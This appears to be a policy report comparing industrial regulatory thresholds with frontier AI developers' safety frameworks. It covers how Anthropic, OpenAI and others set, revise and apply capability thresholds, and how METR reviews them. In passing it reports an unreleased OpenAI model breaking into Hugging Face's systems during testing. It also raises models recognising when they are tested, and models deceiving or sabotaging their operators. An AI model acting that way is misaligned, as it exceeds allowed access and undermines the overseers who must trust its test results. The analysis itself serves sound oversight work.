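Courts can strike down a clause that has powerful defenders, as the D.C. Circuit did with the exemption for malfunctioning plants, but they are less well placed to run the system that replaces it. In Gujarat the court created the audit system, but the pollution board thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the board was not following up on them, but the court refused.

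Firms that already pay for a safeguard may want their rivals to pay for it too, and not necessarily for the public's benefit. In the 1970s, power companies could reduce sulphur pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* recounts how eastern producers of high-sulphur coal joined with environmentalists to influence the Clean Air Act. As a result, every new coal-fired power station had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, even if it burned low-sulphur coal, so western coal lost much of its advantage.

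Most attempts to replace self-judgement are slow. The costs come early and fall on firms that know they will bear them, while the benefits are uncertain and go to people who may never notice them. The Pentagon's outside assessments stalled over cost, and the stricter American capital plan of 2023 stalled after the banks campaigned against it. Delay also exposes a reform to elections, and a new president's freeze on regulations soon covered the proposed rewrite of the health data rule.

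### Lines in the wrong place

The scrubber requirement shows what can go wrong with a fixed rule. The rule was clear and compliance was easy to check, but a power station burning clean coal had to buy the same equipment as one burning dirty coal. A limit on the sulphur leaving the chimney would have been nearly as definite and would have let the owner choose the cheaper method.

Size can also be a poor guide to harm. If the strictest rules start at 100 tons, a hundred plants that could each emit 99 tons escape them, although together they could emit 9,900 tons. *Environmental Federalism when Numbers Matter More than Size* (Adelman, 2014) raises this problem for the Clean Air Act. Curtis, Miao and colleagues note that when a policy covers only plants of a certain size or in certain places, activity may move to plants it doesn't cover.

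Fixed lines also go out of date. A dollar threshold covers more firms each year through inflation alone. Many hospitals failed to update their decisions under the health data rule's looser test, but a fixed list written in 2003 would also have become outdated.

A regulator can address some of this by treating a bright line as a minimum and keeping the power to add cases below it, much as FERC once wanted to do for the grid. Harmless cases above the line are easier to handle because their owners have good reason to apply for an exemption. But qualified staff must review the applications, and a shortage of such staff is often why the regulator wanted a fixed line.

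## How AI safety frameworks leave thresholds to the developer

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide what would make a model dangerous, then test for it and judge the results. Most of them publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they test these models and when they add safeguards. In most of the older regimes, someone other than the regulated party wrote the test.

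Under a typical framework, the developer picks the dangers it considers serious enough to plan for, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For each danger, it defines a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Its staff test each new model, and its managers determine whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, judges whether they are good enough, and decides whether to release the model.

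Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but doesn't seem to have published a replacement by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document for meeting legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 and may have changed the wording since.

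### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify for a threshold. Requiring that it be measurable makes sense in a document built around tests, but a danger that nobody knows how to measure may still be serious. OpenAI keeps some of these dangers on a research list, without thresholds.

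Developers have set thresholds for different risks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, arguing that it did not fit the criteria. Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it has none for hacking.

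Each company may have had sensible reasons for the scope it chose, and Anthropic deals with other harms through other policies. But when a developer leaves a danger out of its framework, the framework never produces a determination about that danger that anyone could dispute.

### How much help is "significant"?

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's equivalent refers to "meaningful" assistance. If 20% of novices completed a planning exercise with a search engine and 30% completed it with the model, the completion rate would be ten percentage points higher with the model, or higher by half. Neither company has published a figure that would determine whether that increase is significant, so two careful people could easily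 disagree.

The comparison also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher weapons threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates help because each new model would otherwise make the next one look less remarkable. Meta's 2025 test was instead whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that test would exclude a model just as dangerous as one already on the market.

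Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most detailed definition. A model can cross it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For any other model to cross it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and think the trend will likely lead to still faster progress. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

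Anthropic gives an example in which normal progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine every year. Double that rate means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose that the company measures a factor of 60. On a baseline of nine, progress is running at

$$\frac{\ln 60}{\ln 9} \approx 1.86$$

times the normal rate, which is below the threshold. If the baseline were seven, the same measurement would give 2.10 and the model would be above it. Nobody has to misreport anything for the answer to change. Two teams only have to disagree about how fast progress used to be.

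Version 3.4 also clarified that the acceleration threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. That is defensible, but it means a shortage of computer chips could keep a model below the threshold.

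OpenAI's top threshold for self-improvement is somewhat easier for outsiders to check. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. But no one can confirm that this has happened until the acceleration has been under way for months.

xAI's 2025 framework had real numbers. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, and only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider with the same questions could check both figures, but xAI chose the questions and the limits, and a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The first number also measures whether the model refuses, which is different from what it could do for someone who got round the refusal.

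### From test results to a determination

The developer normally runs the tests, so the result depends partly on how hard it works to bring out the model's full ability, which is known as elicitation. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or testers may have given it poor instructions and too little time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compared 12 developers' documents. Seven covered elicitation and nine covered how often to test, but xAI's covered neither.

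Somebody must then decide what uncertain results mean. When OpenAI tested a model called Astra in August 2026, it could not rule out that the model was Critical, the higher of its two levels, so it treated the model as possibly Critical. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, but doubt counts in favour of safeguards because the company asks whether it can rule the threshold out. Assante wanted power companies to treat their assets in the same way.

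Anthropic's thresholds differ in how they handle doubt. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems is met if a catastrophic result is "plausible". For automated research, Anthropic must determine that the threshold has been met. The phrase "observe or expect" lets the company act before the acceleration has happened, which is safer than waiting for it. But it also makes the threshold depend on a forecast, which outsiders cannot check in advance, just as the EPA could not check a smelter's.

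The company may soon have to make that determination. In its filing for a stock market listing, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Google DeepMind has made its framework less dependent on a single threshold. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels below its existing Critical Capability Levels. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model at the lower level gets an assessment and safeguards proportionate to the risk. As with the grid's low, medium and high tiers, the value of the lower level depends on how much it requires, and "proportionate" safeguards may require very little.

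### How safe is safe enough

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at the High level need these safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right as a reading of the text, since a company that was 70% sure and one that was 99% sure could both say that they had sufficiently minimised the risk.

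Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make anyone, including top-tier states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level four on the research institute RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, but it does not promise to reach level four. Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks is a strengthened version of RAND's level two.

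Anthropic at least makes this gap visible, which a single vague promise would not. But the company has committed only to its plan, not to the more impressive column beside it.

Anthropic must also explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A company that expects to earn a lot from a model is a poor judge of that tradeoff for everyone else. FERC had a similar concern in 2008, when it stopped power companies from using "acceptance of risk" as a reason to skip safeguards on a shared grid.

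### Who can overrule the safety staff

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. (The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed these risks, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

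At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination". They then send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The policy doesn't specify whose view prevails if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

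Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than an ordinary advisory panel because it can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, a full outside review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has passed that threshold, so the compulsory review starts only after the company has made the decision that outside reviewers would be most useful for checking. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the company.

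Anthropic's staff may be a better check. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. Someone with inside knowledge revealed MORSECORP's score, but that person could rely on a law against false claims and a share of the settlement.

Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to its web page on the framework. OpenAI has recently gone further in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside organisations, including METR, will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and publication, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision.

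### When a rival goes ahead

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that a company may achieve little by holding back if less careful rivals continue, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

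The last two conditions are weaker than they look. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, so one careless company could weaken safeguards across the industry. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the danger grows, because once the rival's model is available, each further unsafe model adds less to the total risk.

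Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make a good case for its own safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. The most likely situation, though, is probably that at least one rival is close behind, with weak safeguards or safeguards that outsiders cannot assess. Neither promise would apply then, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve, and the risk report must compare Anthropic with its competitors.

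Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a looser clause, under which the company might adopt its own protocols or not depending on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta hardly needed a competitor clause, since the phrase "uniquely enable" in its framework could already allow it to take rivals' models into account.

### Changing the thresholds

The developer can also rewrite the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It doesn't have to give earlier notice, so it could raise a threshold the same week a model was about to reach it. Anthropic issued four revisions in the five months after February 2026. Most were modest, and at least one gave the Trust more power.

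At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's framework and leadership makes the decision, as it does for models. Power companies could write weak grid standards, but FERC still had to approve them. No outside body has to approve changes to an AI safety framework, although some new laws require developers to publish their frameworks.

METR found that all 12 of the policies it compared explained how the company would update them. Only eight included conditions for halting development.

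### Two attempts to score the texts

Coggins and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's April 2025 framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used a method from the study of technology that classifies how an object affects its users' choices; a locked door, for instance, refuses entry. They applied it to what the framework requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and compared the framework's coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks that MIT maintains.

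The paper finds that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in its catalogue, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The limited coverage is not very damaging, because the catalogue includes many problems that a policy on catastrophes was never meant to cover. The objection to releasing "Medium" models is partly a complaint about having thresholds at all, since any threshold lets through what is below it. The chief executive's discretion is the most important finding, because it makes every other requirement depend on one person's judgement, subject to the board.

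The study's conclusion is about what OpenAI's 2025 framework allows, and the company often does more than it has to. In August 2026, it introduced monitoring that can lead staff to pause a training run if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. This is OpenAI's current practice, but the 2025 framework doesn't require it. The findings will need rechecking when the company publishes its new framework.

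*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) covered more companies in less depth. It scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even the highest-scoring developer could have reached 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capabilities that would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

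These scores measure what a company wrote down, so a developer that ignores its detailed framework would score higher than one that follows a short one. Some of the criteria may also be premature, because AI developers don't have the decades of accident data that an airline can use to set a tolerable level of risk.

Two of the scores are also out of date. Google DeepMind has since added its tracked levels and stronger security. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, which could raise or lower its score. The new policy adds regular risk reports and the prospect of outside review, but it drops the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. OpenAI's score still applies to its current text.

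### Why developers want room to judge

The tests for whether a model has reached a threshold are immature. Anthropic once specified some of its methods in advance, including how much computing power to use for elicitation and how wide a safety margin to leave below a threshold. It dropped these figures in 2024 because new research kept making them obsolete and nobody knew enough to say how wide the margin should be. A fixed test can miss a new danger or raise false alarms about an old one. Models may also learn to recognise when someone is testing them, which would make a pass weak evidence that they are safe.

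The dangers also change over time. OpenAI first wrote its framework in 2023, well before its models approached the framework's thresholds. During testing in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concludes that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework and covers training as well as release. A rigid rule written in 2023 might have focused on the wrong stage of development.

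These are good arguments against fixing a test for years ahead, but much weaker ones against fixing a test for the next model. A developer could publish, before it finishes training, which tests it will run and what results would count as reaching the threshold. It could still add tests if it discovered something new, but dropping one because the result was inconvenient would be harder.

The frameworks do not explain why the developer should be the judge. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It adds that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for reviewing its risk reports. For now, none of the five developers' frameworks allows an outsider to overrule the developer, though Anthropic's Trust comes closest to having that power.

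| | Threshold | Who judges | Standard | Record | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four descriptions of dangerous ability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Benefits justify the risks | Risk report every three to six months, published with redactions | The board; the Trust if the case depends on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical levels in three fields | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The board |
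| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Internal governance bodies | Risk is acceptable | Risk assessments, some of them published | No outsider |
| Meta, 2025 | Levels of risk tied to catastrophic scenarios | The company | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | Internal risk assessment | No outsider |
| xAI, 2025 | Maximum rates of unsafe or dishonest answers | The company | Fewer than one in 20 restricted questions answered | Test results | No outsider |

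## How developers have rewritten and applied their own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, when their models were well short of most of the thresholds. By the end of 2026, both companies had rewritten them and declared that their models had reached some of the thresholds. Anyone can compare versions of a framework, but the declarations are harder to check because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

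### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each one required. GovAI recounts that Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. A footnote made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

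The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since 2023. The main changes were:

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI development; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Ability to survive and copy itself now prompts more tests, not stronger safeguards; up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
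| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split into two levels | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals; new sabotage threshold | No implied promise to pause; lower research threshold removed |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review | Weapons threshold narrower in one respect |
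| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some of the loosening has a good explanation. Anthropic found that assessing its models every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests, and using better tests twice a year may well be more useful. It also said that it had chosen the threshold for self-copying models as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the abilities described in that threshold didn't call for ASL-3.

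On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard to a model for the first time. Its reasoning was decent. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen because someone gets around the filters than because an employee steals the model. But the timing still justifies some suspicion, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it could have met the old standard.

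In May 2026, Anthropic widened its higher weapons threshold in one respect and narrowed it in another. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached that threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The damage now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model has to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought the new threshold described a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would consider only that scenario.

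### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 mainly because it could not control the overall risk alone. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Although it conceded that this had not yet happened, it split the policy into measures it would take regardless of what others did and measures it thought the whole industry should take, and moved the expensive security standards into the second group.

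Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. The public could therefore get a misleading picture of the risk. This is the penalty account from the first section, except that here the regulated party was describing its own incentive. Nobody outside the company could overrule a decision not to declare a threshold crossed.

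GovAI's reviewers disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without adopting the new reports. They also complained that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. But they had never thought a pause very likely, and the exception for rivals had already made it conditional. They concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had also kept all its existing safeguards.

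That seems a fair verdict on the choice Anthropic faced, but the argument about incentives deserves more scepticism than GovAI gave it. A meat plant would also record its temperatures more honestly if a bad reading never forced it to throw away meat. Honest records are useful mainly because someone can act on them, and under the new policy Anthropic still decides whether to act. It could instead have fixed the incentive by keeping the consequence and letting an outsider decide when it applied. Anthropic itself thinks outsiders should probably have this role across the industry.

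If the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find that thresholds had not been crossed, its findings from before 2026 deserve a little less trust.

### Moving the research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into a lower and a higher threshold. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make an "affirmative case" that the risks had been reduced to an acceptable level. A model would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

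Version 3.0 kept only the higher level, which it defined as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic no longer has to write the affirmative case, though its risk reports may cover some of the same ground. By August, according to Mowshowitz, many of its engineers thought AI might be able to replace junior staff within several months, so the level Anthropic had deleted was probably the one its models would have reached next.

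By July 2026 the baseline had changed too, from the 2018–2024 rate of progress to a rate that could be as high as Anthropic's in its fastest extended period without much help from AI. Suppose progress on some index averaged 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, and 15 points a year in that fastest period. A year with 24 points of progress would be 2.4 times the old baseline but 1.6 times the new one. The comparison is rough, because the threshold in version 3.0 concerned what a model could do, while the current one concerns how fast progress is. The current threshold is stricter in one way, since Anthropic can meet it by expecting a doubling before observing one.

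Anthropic made the latest change on 8 July 2026, explaining that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The four rewrites in under two years support that explanation. The next risk report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so it applied a definition that was one week old.

### How close is 1.97 to 2?

The evaluation group METR (2026) had questioned how Anthropic assessed this threshold before the August report. In February, Anthropic had concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Much of it came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion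 mainly because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic had reached it.

When Anthropic's next big model, Mythos Preview, was well above the trend, the company attributed the jump to people. *Autonomy Threat Models*, which summarizes the company's reasoning, gives four grounds. Interviews traced the gains to particular human discoveries. The trend line measured what had gone into building the model, not what the model could contribute. Staff seemed to be about four times as productive with it, which Anthropic thought was far too little to double the pace of progress. Early reports of big discoveries by AI had not held up.

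Quadrupling researchers' productivity can speed up a company's progress by much less than four times, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for the same computers to finish the same experiment.

METR's outside checks were limited at this stage. In June, METR tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks (METR, 2026). The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR's September check on Mythos 5.1 relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026).

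In its second risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. It also said that the February rating should have been "low". On automated research, it said that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

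The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had access to this version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate.

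At 1.97 times the normal rate, Anthropic would make 23.6 months of normal progress in a year, about eleven days short of the 24-month threshold. If the true figure is normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess but a reasonable one, there is a 46% chance that it is above two. The estimate is therefore too close to the threshold to show whether the company has crossed it.

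METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed at that point, so the disagreement was narrower than it sounds. METR's better complaint was that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", although both were true.

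On the same day METR published a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reduced it to the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimates behind that headline, as Brinsa sets them out, were much less certain:

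| Measure, October 2026 | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trend in a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same trend, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

A doubling counts only if Anthropic also finds it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

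In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Careful people could reach different answers from the same few sentences of policy and much the same evidence.

### Declared on a forecast

On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that it *had* met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both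 be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Mowshowitz had predicted in August that if a lab's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the lab would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could still have defended saying the threshold had not been met. That decision is hard to explain if developers simply weaken their thresholds over time.

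Anthropic had less to lose from the declaration than it would have had a year earlier, because its new policy did not attach a pause to it. The episode therefore fits Anthropic's argument that companies will be more candid when candour has lighter consequences. The declaration was also made in a prospectus. A company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus may have to answer to investors in court, so the penalty for staying silent was probably higher than in a voluntary safety report. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

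Investors may even have welcomed the news that Anthropic was above a threshold, because it was also evidence that the product worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that AI improving AI was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. In most of the older regimes, being above a threshold is only bad for the firm.

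The immediate consequences were modest. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for the security research, logs and behaviour checks described in the previous section, along with better internal attempts to break its safeguards. In August, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing this list and that finishing it would not be enough. Anthropic said only, in the amended prospectus, that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

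The way Anthropic met the threshold may also affect outside review. The policy requires a full review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold. The November determination rested on future models, so one possible reading of the policy is that no such model exists yet. This may not matter much in practice, because Anthropic's plan includes outside review of its reports at this threshold and METR was already doing some of it, but it would matter more if Anthropic's relationship with METR worsened.

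Larger measures followed on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had:

- delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment;
- paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved;
- decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

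Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the policy did not require it, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's intentions than about whether the threshold works. It went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he read the prospectus as saying Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but the benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

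### What the redactions hide

Anthropic gave METR much better access than regulators in some of the older regimes have ever had. Between August and October, METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed the researchers who could explain both. The terms also improved over the autumn. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary. It could have vetoed METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. By November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material mattered.

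Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. It also included forecasts for future models, and the November determination depended on forecasts. Outsiders can read the determination and the definition it was supposed to satisfy, but not the evidence connecting them.

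The redactions are justified, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research, even as evidence that the research is speeding up too much, could add to the risk. But the same reason will apply to every important determination about this threshold, so the public will probably never be able to check them, and a lot will depend on whoever gets to see the private version. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

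METR does not face quite the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat, who needed the plant's fee. Its September assessment was unpaid. But it needs Anthropic to give it access again, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. A reviewer could be more blunt if a regulator guaranteed its access.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this. It had correctly decided that the safeguard was required and had not rewritten the threshold, but it failed to apply the filters to one group of users.

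### An "ambiguous" requirement at OpenAI

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The 2023 version had four risk levels and let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version cut the levels to High and Critical, dropped persuasion as a risk category, and added the competitor clause. It also tied each level to particular kinds of safeguards, which led to an argument the first time a model reached the High level for hacking.

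That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming system that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High. This determination was cautious, and the dispute was about what it required OpenAI to do.

The 2025 text seemed to require two protections for a model with High hacking ability, one against misuse by customers and one against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work. OpenAI put the first in place. The Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the second. It said this broke both OpenAI's own framework and California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

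OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require protection against misalignment only when a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability, so OpenAI concluded that the requirement did not apply. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

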